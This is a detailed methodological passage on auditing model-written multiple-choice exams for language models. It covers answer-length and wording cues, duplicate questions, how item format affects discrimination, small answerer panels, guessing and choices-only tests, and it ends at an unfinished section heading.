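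In *Improving Multiple Choice Questions Using Synthetic Data*, Bialik and Cummings of QuestionWell, a company that sells a question generator, counted overlong keys together with four other flaws. The other flaws were absolute terms, fill-in-the-blank items, items that amount to true or false, and options such as "all of the above". A key was too long if it had at least 1.2 times as many characters as the longest distractor and at least five more. On average, 55.1% of the questions in a quiz by GPT-4.1 nano had none of the five flaws, as did 69.2% in one by Gemini 2.5 Flash. So at most 45% and 31% of their questions had an overlong key, and the true rates could be far lower. Both models are small and cheap, and the quizzes all came from one prompt. Bialik and Cummings add that keys that stood out as the longest option kept appearing in early trials even when they showed the models 10 to 20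 good questions, but they don't say how often.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) also found that the machine-generated distractors in a commonsense benchmark were often shorter than the correct answers. In half the items, the shortest option was more than 17% shorter than the longest.

With so little published on particular writers, a builder needs to measure the habit directly. The simplest test is to score an imaginary answerer that always picks the longest option:

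1. Count the characters in every option.
2. Give the item one point if the key is the longest option. If several options tie for longest and the key is among them, divide the point by the number tied.
3. Average the points and compare the result with chance, which is the average of one divided by the number of options.

For 200 four-option items, luck alone will usually put this score between 19% and 31%. A score of 40% would mean that length gives the answer away far too often. Human-written exams also fall short of the ideal. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to 839 four-option questions from Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for medical, nursing, psychology and pharmacy training, where the rule scored 34.6%. A model-written exam that scores 35% therefore gives answers away by length about as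 often as these national exams do.

Bialik and Cummings' threshold is more useful for finding individual items to rewrite. It would flag a key of 30 characters beside distractors of 25 or fewer, but not a key of 12 beside distractors of 9, where the difference is hard to see. Some keys will meet the threshold by chance, so the count of flagged items needs a control. A builder can find every item in which one option, right or wrong, stands out in length by that margin, and then check how often that option is the key. With four options and no length habit, that option should be the key about a quarter of the time.

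Telling a model to avoid long correct answers can create the opposite habit. *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology* prompted GPT-4 to keep the choices similar in length and to avoid making the correct one the longest. If a model followed the second instruction perfectly but still varied the lengths, a test-taker could always rule out the longest option, raising the chance of guessing right on a four-option question from 25% to 33%. If always picking the longest option scores well below chance, that is therefore also a sign that option length gives away information about the answer.

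Answerers use option length as a cue. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this cue from medical questions, and accuracy fell.

### Telltale wording in the options

Piercy and colleagues tested the longest-option rule and four others, none of which needs a language model. The first picks the shortest option, and the second picks the option that shares the most words and short phrases with the stem. The third picks the option least like the rest, and the fourth picks the one most like the rest. Across the six video benchmarks, the best of the five rules scored between 2.9 and 9.7 points above chance.

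Those margins are somewhat too large, because Piercy and colleagues chose the best rule separately for each benchmark after seeing the results. With five rules, one will often beat chance by luck. A builder can avoid this by using half of the items to choose the rule and the other half to score it.

A single rule can miss an obvious cue. *Test Taking Savvy Isn't Knowledge*, a WGU Labs article about an AI system that writes skills assessments, gives an example about a pupil with a 504 plan, which sets out a US pupil's special arrangements at school. The plan allows extra time, the pupil requests it during a quiz, and the question is what the teacher should do. The key is "Provide the extended time exactly as listed in the 504 plan". The longest-option rule fails because the key is the shortest of the three options. The overlap rule finds it because the key repeats five content words from the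 stem, while each distractor repeats three. WGU Labs found the question easy to guess and attributed this to a professional term that appears in the key but in neither distractor.

Another of its examples shows how an answerer can rule out an option by comparing it with the others. A question about believing that nursing ability can improve offers "fixed mindset", "growth mindset" and "reflective practice". The first two are obvious opposites, so an answerer can discard the third. Applying the most-alike rule also eliminates the third, since the other two share a word. Guessing between those two gives a 50% chance of being right, compared with 33% for guessing among all three.

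A builder can collect every option that contains an absolute term, such as "always", "never" or "only", and count how many are keys. In a four-option exam, about a quarter should be. If 60 options contain such a word and only 4 are keys, where 15 would be expected, an answerer can cross out options with these words and usually be right. Nguyen lists absolute terms among the weaknesses of AI-written distractors, but Bialik and Cummings' pooled figures don't show how often models use them. In *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, an older study of questions written by university teachers, 5.9% of 1,682 multiple-choice items had this flaw.

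The same method works for negations. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), data science instructors found items in which every distractor contained a negation and the key didn't. They also found stems that hinted at the answer, and keys that stood out because the options had different formats. About two-thirds of the generated questions fell short of their aims, but the instructors don't report how many had each fault.

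Formatting can also give away the key. QuestionWell's *Item writing flaws contaminated one of the most widely used AI datasets* describes a flaw that Nvidia researcher Eric Tramel found in MMLU-Pro. Many correct options began with a stray space, and picking options with that space scored twice as high as random guessing in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Human reviewers would probably never notice the space, so a program should also compare keys and distractors on spaces, capital letters and final punctuation.

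Some benchmark builders already automate much of this checking. For *EgoTools* (2026), a video benchmark with eight options per question, a program checked for correct answers unevenly spread across positions, answers of unusual length, near-duplicate options and too many shared words between question and answer. It then shuffled the options with a recorded seed, a starting number that lets others reproduce the order. For exams in general, Moore's *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design* used SAQUET, a free program that checks items against 19 item-writing rules, including rules on length, grammar and repeated words.

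### Repeated stems and low variety

Models also reuse the same wording from one question to the next. Tang and colleagues print seven questions that Llama 3.2 3B wrote before steering. Four begin "What is the term for" and two begin "What is the world's largest". The questions were chosen to illustrate steering, so they are weak evidence of how common such openings are. To measure that, an exam builder can group the stems by their first five words and report what share of the exam is in the largest groups. Some repetition is normal. In medical exams, for example, many questions are about the most likely diagnosis. The figure therefore needs to be compared with the same figure for human-written questions on the same material.

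Chatbots can also repeat entire questions. Abouzeid and colleagues compared the questions that three users got from the same prompts and classed 6 of the 117 as exact repeats, four from Bing and two from ChatGPT-3.5. They classed another 73% to 80% of each chatbot's questions as similar, but this is less informative because a shared patient age or closing question was enough to count. Exact repeats across users are a security risk, because a candidate who knows the syllabus could generate some of the exam at home. Repeats within a single exam waste space. Reviewers in *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* marked 14% of the AI-written questions as duplicates, compared with 7% of the human-written ones.

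Exact matching misses duplicate questions that are worded differently. Pairwise cosine distance can detect them, and *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) uses it to compare writer models. A separate model turns each question into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The distance between two lists is near zero when the questions are almost equivalent and larger when they have little in common. The average distance over all pairs (19,900 in a 200-question exam) measures the variety of the whole exam.

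The average distance between questions can hide duplicates. An exam with 20 near-identical questions on each of ten unrelated topics would still have a high average, because most pairs come from different topics. The distance from each question to its nearest neighbour would reveal these duplicates, and sorting by it shows a reviewer the most likely ones first. Low variety may also favour the writer model on its own exam, which is another reason to record both figures for each writer.

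## Measuring how format changes discrimination

An exam's average discrimination depends on the quality of its items and on their formats. If true-false items separate models poorly whoever writes them, a writer model that produces many of them will get a low average even if it writes them well. BenchBench shows how much the averages differ between its six shared writer models, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from format.

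### Discrimination in the BenchBench exams

Zheng and colleagues calculated discrimination for the core items that a program could mark and averaged it for each writer. The table's first three columns of figures cover all nine exams, and the last three give average discrimination in individual exams.

| Writer model | Discrimination, all exams | Items with negative values | Mean p | Computer science, English | Computer science, Chinese | Medicine with images |
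|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.301 | 7.0% | 0.826 | 0.291 | 0.391 | 0.235 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.241 | 7.8% | 0.840 | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.225 |
| DeepSeek chat | 0.213 | 9.5% | 0.812 | 0.173 | 0.277 | 0.128 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 0.209 | 8.8% | 0.857 | 0.209 | 0.366 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.205 | 9.8% | 0.836 | 0.183 | 0.346 | 0.220 |
| Qwen3-Next | 0.189 | 12.3% | 0.808 | 0.242 | 0.434 | 0.222 |

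Only GPT-5 mini's overall average discrimination reaches 0.30, the level above which the University of Washington calls an item good. Qwen3-Next wrote the hardest items and had the lowest average, so making items harder didn't by itself make them better at separating models.

The ranking of the writers changes from exam to exam. Qwen3-Next ranks last overall but first in Chinese computer science. Llama 4 Maverick ranks first of the six in English computer science but last in Chinese computer science. Grok 4.1 Fast, one of two extra writers in the English exam, scored 0.307 there, higher than any of the six. Anyone building an exam should therefore test writers in its subject and language instead of choosing one from the overall ranking.

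For five of the six writers, discrimination was also higher in Chinese than in English. Perhaps command of Chinese varies more across the panel than command of English. If so, the Chinese items partly measure language ability.

The overall averages need checking against the released data, because the item counts behind them are inconsistent. The overall table lists 707 core items for GPT-5 mini, but the three exams shown here alone contain 834. The table lists 5,137 core items across the six writers, about a third of the 14,893 that Zheng and colleagues report elsewhere. The averages may come from a subset of the data.

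It is also unclear whether the averages leave out items that every model answered correctly, which have no discrimination value, or count them as zero. There are probably many such items, since p is above 0.8. If 40 of 100 items have no value and the other 60 average 0.35, the overall average is 0.35 if the 40 are left out and 0.21 if they count as zero. Anyone who publishes an average should say which method they used.

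### Separating the writer from the format mix

Zheng and colleagues conclude that an exam's measured discrimination reflects both the quality of its questions and its mix of formats. They don't publish discrimination for each format, and they didn't test the same questions in different formats, so their results don't show whether changing the format would raise or lower an exam's discrimination.

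The averages are also a poor measure of how well free-answer items separate models, because Zheng and colleagues left the answers marked by a judge model, about 22% of the answers to core items, out of the discrimination figures. Open-ended and structured items make up about 27% of the core, so the figures mostly describe multiple choice. If a writer's open-ended items separate models unusually well, its average barely rises.

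A builder who has discrimination values for each format can remove the effect of the mix of formats by reweighting. Suppose that items by writers A and B both have an average discrimination of 0.20 in the one-option format and 0.35 in the several-option format. A's exam contains 90% one-option items, so its average is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.215. B's contains 60%, so its average is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.26. B's average is higher only because its exam has more several-option items. If the builder weights both exams as 75% one-option and 25% several-option, both average about 0.24.

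Reweighting can also reverse an order. Writer C is slightly better than the other two in both formats:

| Writer | One-option items | Several-option items | Mix in its exam | Average as written | Average at 75/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.35 | 90/10 | 0.215 | 0.238 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 60/40 | 0.260 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.37 | 90/10 | 0.235 | 0.258 |

C's exam has a lower average than B's, although C writes better items of both kinds. If both exams had the same mix of the two kinds, C's average would be higher.

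The method needs enough items of each format from each writer. The 1,121 several-option items in BenchBench's core come from 56 exams (one per writer in each subject variant), so each exam has about 20. The 99 judgment items average fewer than two per exam. A builder could compare writers on several-option items by pooling all the subjects, but a comparison within one subject would be very noisy.

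Reweighting by format does not remove other differences between the writers. If one writer's several-option items are also harder or cover different topics, the builder should compare items of the same difficulty and topic, which makes each group even smaller.

The mix of formats also affects each item's discrimination value. When 90% of the exam is one-option items, a several-option item that draws on a somewhat different skill will correlate less with the rest-of-exam score than it would in a balanced exam. To avoid this, a builder can correlate every item with the same score for each answerer, such as the answerer's average over all the writers' exams, with each format weighted equally and the item itself left out.

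Even after these corrections, reweighting only estimates what a writer's average would be with a different mix of the items it tends to write. Measuring the effect of changing a question's format requires matched versions of each question in different formats.

### Do writers with more broken items discriminate less?

Zheng and colleagues propose another explanation for the differences between writers: many exams are hard because of ambiguity and unreliable keys, which add noise and weaken the link between ability and success. Writers with more broken items tended to have lower discrimination on their remaining items, with a correlation of about −0.62.

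The published overall figures for the six writers give a correlation of −0.62. But with only six points, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. If there were no link, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as −0.62 nearly one time in five. The 95% interval runs from about −0.95 to 0.38, so the data are compatible with a very strong negative link, no link, or a modest positive one.

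Much of the correlation also depends on one writer. GPT-5 mini has the fewest broken items and the highest discrimination, and without it the correlation weakens to −0.15. In Chinese computer science, the correlation is −0.56, but it is about 0.10 without Llama 4 Maverick, which has 23.9% broken items. The correlation is −0.54 in medicine with images and close to zero in English computer science, which has eight writers.

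The explanation is still plausible, because a filter that misses some wrong answer keys and other flaws will leave more of them in a careless writer's exam. But format could produce the same pattern. The checks removed several-option items about three times as often as one-option items, so a writer that produces many several-option items will tend to have a higher broken rate. If those items also discriminate less, broken rate and low discrimination will be correlated even if neither causes the other.

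Comparing individual items would be a better test. Within one format and subject, a builder could have people review 50 retained items with low discrimination and 50 with high discrimination, without telling them which is which. If undetected flaws lower discrimination, the reviewers should find more flaws in the low-discrimination items.

### What a small panel can show

With ten answerers, an item's discrimination is a correlation over ten points. If the true correlation is zero, the standard error is about 1/√(n − 1) for n answerers, or 0.33 for ten. A measured value of 0.30 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.8, so the item could be excellent or bad enough that the builder should remove it. An item whose true value is 0.20 would come out negative about three times in ten, so a negative value from ten answerers is a reason to reread the item but too little evidence to delete it.

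If the errors on the items were independent, an average over 250 items would have a standard error of about 0.02. That would be small enough to tell GPT-5 mini's 0.301 from Qwen3-Next's 0.189, but too large to rank DeepSeek, Doubao and Gemini, whose overall averages are within 0.008 of each other.

The errors aren't independent, though, because the same ten models answer every item. One answering model with an unusual pattern of strengths can shift hundreds of discrimination values at once, and adding more items won't fix that. To see how much the results depend on the choice of answering models, a builder can leave out one at a time, recalculate every writer's average, and check whether the ranking of writers changes.

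Models from the same family add less information than unrelated ones because they tend to make the same mistakes. BenchBench's ten answerers come from only six families. Very large panels can have the same problem. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but only 869 were distinct, and they were built from 50 combinations of base family and size. Two random halves of the 1,000 gave almost identical difficulty estimates for MMLU items (correlation 0.99). Because both halves drew on the same families, this shows that the estimates are precise for models of those kinds, but they might differ for other models.

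*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) estimated the difficulty and discrimination of 1,000 MMLU-Pro items using answers from 122 models. The estimates stayed fairly stable when the analysis resampled the models or left out each developer's models in turn, which suggests that 122 models are enough to estimate discrimination for these items. Few exam builders can run that many models, but if their exam includes some existing items, they can often reuse published answers to those items.

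The strength of the models on the panel matters as well as their number. Zhou and colleagues included four deliberately weak models among their 12. They selected the 400 items with the highest discrimination parameters from 11 benchmarks. Across the whole panel, the variance in scores was 0.184 on these items, compared with 0.043 on the full set. Among the strong models alone, the variance on the selected items was zero to four decimal places, so the items separated weak models from strong ones but hardly distinguished between the strong ones.

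Selecting items by Fisher information, which measures how much an item reveals about models at a given level of ability, worked much better. An item that separates only weak models provides little information about strong ones. With 1,000 items chosen this way, the ranking of the strong models agreed closely with one based on human preferences. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.90, compared with 0.24 for all the items. The comparison included only a handful of strong models, so the exact figures could easily change. Still, a builder who wants to compare leading models should calculate discrimination on a panel of leading models.

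The models in BenchBench's panel date from 2025 or earlier, and most are cheap, fast versions. They already answered more than 80% of the items correctly, so the published discrimination values may not hold for today's strongest models.

The prompts also affect what the items measure. Zheng and colleagues told the answerers to give only the final answer. GPT-5 mini can reason internally before it replies, but Llama 3.3 can't, so it has to answer a multi-step problem straight away. Some items may therefore separate models that can reason internally from those that can't, and the same items might have different discrimination values if the answerers could write out their working.

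### How guessing weakens an item

Multiple-choice options let a model be right without knowing the answer, and weak models benefit more because they guess on more questions. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses at random among m options on the rest scores k + (1 − k)/m on average. If strong models know 90% of the answers and weak models know 40%, their scores differ by 50 percentage points on free-response questions. With four options, they score 92.5% and 55%, a gap of 37.5 points. In general, guessing multiplies the gap by 1 − 1/m.

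The last column here gives the discrimination of a typical item for a panel that is half strong and half weak, assuming that the rest of the exam perfectly separates the two groups:

| Format | Strong models | Weak models | Gap in points | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 90% | 40% | 50 | 0.52 |
| Several options out of four, no partial credit | 90.7% | 44% | 46.7 | 0.50 |
| One option out of ten | 91% | 46% | 45 | 0.48 |
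| One option out of four | 92.5% | 55% | 37.5 | 0.43 |
| True-false | 95% | 70% | 25 | 0.33 |

A question with four options, one or more of which are correct, has 15 possible answers, so a blind guess is rarely right. Partial credit would let guesses earn points more often.

Fisher information gives the cost in numbers of items. For the three-parameter model described earlier, an item's information is

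I = a² × (P − c)²(1 − P) / ((1 − c)²P)

where a is the discrimination parameter, c the guessing parameter and P the model's chance of answering correctly. Take a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty. With no guessing, P is 0.5 and the information is 0.25a². With c = 0.25, P rises to 0.625 and the information falls to 0.15a². With c = 0.5, as in a true-false item, it is only 0.083a². A builder therefore needs five four-option items, or nine true-false items, to learn as much about such a model as from three free answers. Multiple choice may still be the better buy, because marking it costs almost nothing.

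Real models can do better than blind guessing by ruling out some distractors or recognising a right answer that they couldn't have produced. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, had Gemini 3 Flash write five-option questions about same-day BBC reports. For one day's questions, they compared six chatbots' answers with and without the options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without, depending on which of three judge models marked the answers.

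Blind guessing explains only part of this difference. Chatbots that knew 71% of the answers and guessed the rest would have scored about 77%. Seeing the options added another 10 points, perhaps because the chatbots, which all had web access, could eliminate some options or use them as search terms.

The weakest model gained most from the options, which is consistent with the guessing argument. GPT-4o mini lost 22 points without them, compared with 13 for Grok 4 and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro, which answered fewer questions. Removing the options widened the gap between GPT-4o mini and Grok 4 by about 9 points. Free answers separated the six chatbots more clearly but left their ranking unchanged.

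Options can also mislead a model that knows the answer. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) gave five models matched multiple-choice and open-ended questions about long recordings. In 19% of the pairs, a model succeeded only with options, and in 6% only without them. The comparison excluded another 39% because the open-ended answer was partly right. All five models answered one question correctly in open-ended form, but four chose a more dramatic distractor when given options. Such a distractor may make a question harder without showing which models understood the recording better.

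Item response models estimate the guessing parameter from test-takers' answers, so it can reflect things other than format. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis, ARC-C, HellaSwag and MMLU, which are all multiple choice, had the highest average guessing rates. But GPQA Diamond, also multiple choice, had a lower rate than HumanEval, a programming benchmark without answer options. Zhou and colleagues suspect that unusually high rates on some items are a sign that models saw the answers in training.

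The guessing parameter (c) also seems to depend on which models are tested. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) found low values for questions that ask a model to mark the answer in a passage. It also found many low values in HellaSwag, but when Zhou and colleagues later analyzed different models, HellaSwag's guessing parameter ranked second highest of 11 benchmarks. An estimated c of 0.4 on a four-option item therefore may not come from the number of options.

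### Studies that compare formats directly

The three main studies that compare formats used questions written by people, so the results are evidence about format itself but may not apply to questions written by a language model.

Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2026), in *EduArt*, tested 12 models on 871 art history questions in seven formats. Of these, 668 came from exercises that professional educators had written for an Italian school publisher, and 203 came from US Advanced Placement exams. This is the most useful of the three because it reports discrimination for each format:

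| Format | Items with a value | Mean discrimination | Share of items at 0.30 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One option | 333 | 0.608 | 92% |
| Fill in the blank, no word list | 75 | 0.532 | 89% |
| Place words in a text | 106 | 0.505 | 79% |
| Fill in the blank from a word list | 69 | 0.501 | 84% |
| Several options | 117 | 0.471 | 78% |
| Find the wrong words in a text | 48 | 0.445 | 94% |
| True-false | 83 | 0.245 | 41% |

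True-false items discriminate least, as the guessing argument predicts, but one-option items discriminate most, which the argument doesn't predict. One-option items rank first partly because the table leaves out items that every model answered correctly, 37 of which were one-option items. Counting those 37 as zero lowers the one-option average to 0.547, just above the 0.532 for blanks without a word list.

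The weakest models account for more of it. On one-option items, Pixtral Large scored 28.6% and GPT-5.4 Nano 62.7%, while the other ten models scored between 83% and 97%. An item that only Pixtral misses has a discrimination of about 0.65 if we use each model's average across the seven formats in place of its total score. Yet that item doesn't separate the other 11 models from each other. Spinaci and colleagues also conclude that their one-option items mainly separate weak models from capable ones.

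The other formats separate the best models more than one-option items do. The five best models on one-option items scored between 94.3% and 96.5%, with overlapping confidence intervals, but their averages across all seven formats ranged from 64.8% to 82.8%. Finding wrong words in a text was especially hard. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.8% on this task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 6.2%, although they were less than two points apart on one-option items. Such a large gap may partly reflect how well each model handles an unusual task.

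Several other things vary along with format in this study. The English questions are all one-option items, while every other format appears only in Italian. One-option items make up 42% of the exam, so the total score is weighted towards the skill they measure, which favours them in the comparison. They are also marked simply right or wrong, while several-option and true-false items can earn partial credit.

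Spinaci and colleagues attribute the low discrimination of true-false items to partial credit. Partial credit may contribute, but it usually preserves information that all-or-nothing marking loses. The 50% chance of guessing each statement correctly seems at least as likely a cause.

Marking rules may also explain why models did slightly worse at filling blanks from a word list (55% correct on average) than without one (57%), even though a list should help. The program accepted near matches only when there was no list. The texts were also different, which may have affected the scores.

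The effect of asking for an explanation also varied by format. When Spinaci and colleagues had the models justify their answers, the change in accuracy across models ranged from −4.0 to 1.1 percentage points on one-option items and from −35.0 to 40.9 points on blanks with a word list. An answer-only prompt like BenchBench's may therefore affect some formats much more than others.

*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats using 96 questions, 32 in each format, from a training provider's question bank about Scrum, a method for organising software teams. Three models averaged 94.5% accuracy on questions that asked for one option, 88.2% on those that asked for several, and 87.5% on true-false questions. The study doesn't report discrimination values, which would mean little with only three models.

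Those differences amount to about two questions out of 32, so they could easily reflect which questions ended up in each group. But the low true-false score is more striking than it looks, because guessing should have raised it most. If the models guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, 87.5% on true-false questions would mean they knew 75% of the answers, while 94.5% on questions with one correct option out of four would mean they knew about 93%.

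Examples from the full question bank suggest why true-false questions were hard. One question was whether a team's list of planned work "might" commit to a goal. The keyed answer was "false", because Scrum requires the commitment, but all three models answered "true" under every prompt. When one word decides the answer, every model can get the question wrong, so it doesn't tell them apart. Some experts might also dispute the keyed answer.

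The third comparison used two separate exams. *SeaExam and SeaBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small open models on 5,451 four-option questions from school exams in Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam, and on 300 open-ended tasks, most of them written by professional linguists and some taken from popular online forums. GPT-4o graded the open-ended answers, and Liu and colleagues converted its grades into a share of high-scoring answers. After this conversion, the models' scores were about 1.37 times as spread out on the open-ended tasks as on the four-option questions.

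Guessing alone could produce a difference of that size. With four options, guessing shrinks the gaps between models' scores to three-quarters of what they would otherwise be, so free answers should spread scores 1.33 times as widely. But the match may be a coincidence, because the two exams cover different material and the spread on the open-ended tasks depends on which grades count as high. The open-ended exam also has only 100 tasks per language, so chance adds more to the differences between models than in the much larger multiple-choice exam.

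MMLU, with four options, and MMLU-Pro, with ten, allow a rougher comparison. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* found a smaller share of poorly discriminating items in MMLU-Pro, and the advantage held at most levels of difficulty. Fewer lucky guesses would help explain this. However, the makers of MMLU-Pro also selected its questions more carefully and had experts review them. The analysis also used different models, 66 older ones for MMLU and 72 newer ones for MMLU-Pro. To isolate the effect of the extra options, a builder would have to test the same models on the same questions with four options and with ten.

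## Testing whether a model can answer without the skill

An exam can separate strong models from weak ones and still let them answer without the knowledge or reasoning it should test. To check for this, the exam's builder can remove something the skill requires, such as the stem, or change something that shouldn't matter, such as the length of the options.

| Test | Result to look for | What it shows | What it leaves open |
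|---|---|---|---|
| Give a model the options without the stem | It beats random guessing | The options help to identify the key, or the model remembers the item | Whether the model used a cue or relevant knowledge |
| Apply a simple rule, such as "pick the longest" | The rule beats random guessing | The options contain a cue | Whether models use the cue |
| Change the options' lengths but keep their meaning | Scores change | Models respond to length | Whether length points to the key in the original exam |
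| Ask a close variant of the same question | Scores fall | Success depended partly on the original version | Whether the variant is simply harder |

### Giving a model only the options

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, ran the choices-only test on 12 models, using 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA (graduate level). Every model scored well above chance, and GPT-5 chose the correct answer for 55.7% of the ARC questions.

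Some of those answers were lucky guesses. If GPT-5 guessed at random whenever it couldn't work out the correct answer, the earlier guessing formula implies that it could work out the answer from the options alone for about 41% of the ARC questions.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger told the models to use any strategy necessary. With a more standard prompt, some models declined to answer and scored slightly lower. Reasoning before answering helped in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and making GPT-5 mini reason for longer helped little.

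Researchers disagree about what it means when a model can pick the right answer from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues (2025) treat it as evidence that a benchmark's options contain cues. Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on the full questions fell after they removed items that models could answer this way. The drop could mean that cues had inflated the scores, or just that the removed items were easy, since a model that knows enough to pick the right option without the question will nearly always pick it with the question.

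Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that models answering from the options alone often succeed by legitimate means. They read 180 of the reasoning texts that three models wrote while answering ARC questions this way. The models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, noticed patterns and guessed the missing question. Sometimes they used a shallow cue, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Relying on a shallow cue roughly halved the odds of a right answer on ARC but had no clear effect on MMLU.

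The main evidence comes from the guessed questions. When a model chose the correct answer, its guessed question matched the original in 83% of cases on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong answer, the match rates were 9% and 13%.

However, a model that picked an option first and made up a question afterwards would produce much the same gap. In the earlier item about heat, light and sound, a model that picked "energy" for any reason would probably propose a question about forms of energy, which would match, while a model that picked "fuel" would propose a question about fuel, which wouldn't. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger checked that the reasoning was informative. For example, more than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could tell from the text which option a model had picked. This shows that the reasoning fits the answer, but the model could still have picked the answer before making up the question.

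Even a model that infers the question from the options may or may not be using the skill being tested. Suppose four options describe what happens to people who crack their knuckles, and only one is true. A model that picks the true one without the stem is using the knowledge that the item tests. But if the stem is a patient's history and the exam should test clinical reasoning, a model that picks the right diagnosis without the history has not reasoned about the patient's case.

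The subject also affects how often a model can infer the question. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest of 12 models reconstructed about 25% of hidden medical questions from their four options. Some reconstructions may have come from memory, since the questions were from existing benchmarks.

The same paper also reports the opposite test, which kept the question stems and removed the options. The average gap between smaller and larger models widened from 10.1 to 13.4 points. The paper attributes much of the multiple-choice score to skill at using the options. Random guessing could explain the wider gap just as well, because guessing among four options would shrink a 13.4-point gap by a quarter, to about 10.1.

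### Separating cues from inferred questions

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations automatically with BenchMarker, a program that checks multiple-choice benchmarks for flaws and is unrelated to BenchBench. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer an item from its options alone and then guess the question, and the program takes a majority vote. A judge model compares the guessed question with the real one. BenchMarker counts a shortcut only if the models choose the correct answer and the guessed question doesn't match.

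One item asks what belongs in a recycling bin and offers used motor oil, a soda can, styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. A model that sees only the choices might pick the can because it is the only drink, and guess that the question was "Which can you drink?" BenchMarker would count that as a shortcut, but it would clear the item if the model worked out that the question was about recycling.

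The rule makes a large difference on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Models found the correct answer from the options alone in 83% of its items, but BenchMarker counted only 6% as shortcuts. Across the 12 benchmarks, the share it counted as shortcuts ranged from 4% to 23%.

These rates could be too low or too high. Because the models choose an answer before they state the question, BenchMarker will miss some items in which a cue led the model to the key and the model then invented a suitable question. But the rule also counts lucky guesses as shortcuts. SocialIQA has the highest rate, 23%, and offers three options per item. If three models guessed independently and never inferred the question, at least two would choose the key 26% of the time, which is more than SocialIQA's rate.

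The shortcut rate also depends on which model takes the test. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, the rate is 31% with GPT-5 alone, 21% with Claude alone and 12% with Gemini alone. The judge adds further error. GPT-5, the best judge, agreed with human labels on 82% of a validation sample. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

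A builder can avoid both problems by separating the two steps:

1. Ask a model to write the missing question from the options, without choosing an answer.
2. Set aside the items whose question it reconstructs.
3. In a fresh session, have the model choose answers to the remaining items from the options alone, and compare its score with chance.

If 140 four-option items remain, random guessing will usually score between 18% and 32%. A higher score suggests that the items contain cues, although the model could also have recognised published items or known that some options are false whatever the question.

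### Simple rules and trained classifiers

A program that always picks the longest option needs no knowledge and can't infer a missing question. If it beats chance by more than luck would explain, the options contain a cue. Piercy and colleagues' five rules, described earlier, provide this kind of evidence, but each rule finds only the cue its author thought of.

A trained classifier can find cues that nobody specified in advance. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, used this approach on sentences written entirely by language models. The task was natural language inference, in which a test-taker reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true, possibly true, or false. This format is close to that of a judgment item.

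Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that paid workers had received for SNLI, a well-known human-written dataset. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Without the premise, its accuracy should be little better than one in three. It reached 72% accuracy on the human-written hypotheses and between 86% and 96% on the model-written ones.

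The models repeated words and phrases that revealed the labels. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs, mostly in false hypotheses. In Mistral's data, 99% of the hypotheses containing "There" were definitely true. A simple classifier using only ten words got more than 60% right on each model's data, but on SNLI it barely did better than always choosing the most common label.

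Checking the answer key wouldn't have revealed this problem. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, compared with 92.7% of SNLI's.

These accuracies overstate what a model could gain on an ordinary exam, because the classifiers were first trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same writer. But some of the cues carry over from one writer to another. A BERT classifier trained only on the human-written data got 88% right on GPT-4's hypotheses, a higher score than it got on the human-written ones. A model that has learned common patterns from human datasets might therefore exploit those patterns in a new model-written exam.

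To run this test, a builder can have the model that wrote the exam produce a few thousand spare items with the same prompt, train a classifier on those items with their stems removed, and score it on the exam. The builder should also vary the examples in the prompt. Two of the words that made Llama's "possibly true" hypotheses identifiable, "Someone" and "catch", came from the prompt's example of that label.

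A model can still benefit from a cue when wrong answers lose points. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber suggest negative marking, with the option to abstain, to discourage guessing. On a four-option item, deducting a third of a point for a wrong answer gives a blind guess an average score of zero. But if a cue lets the model rule out two distractors, guessing between the remaining two options still scores a third of a point on average.

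### Changing the length of the options

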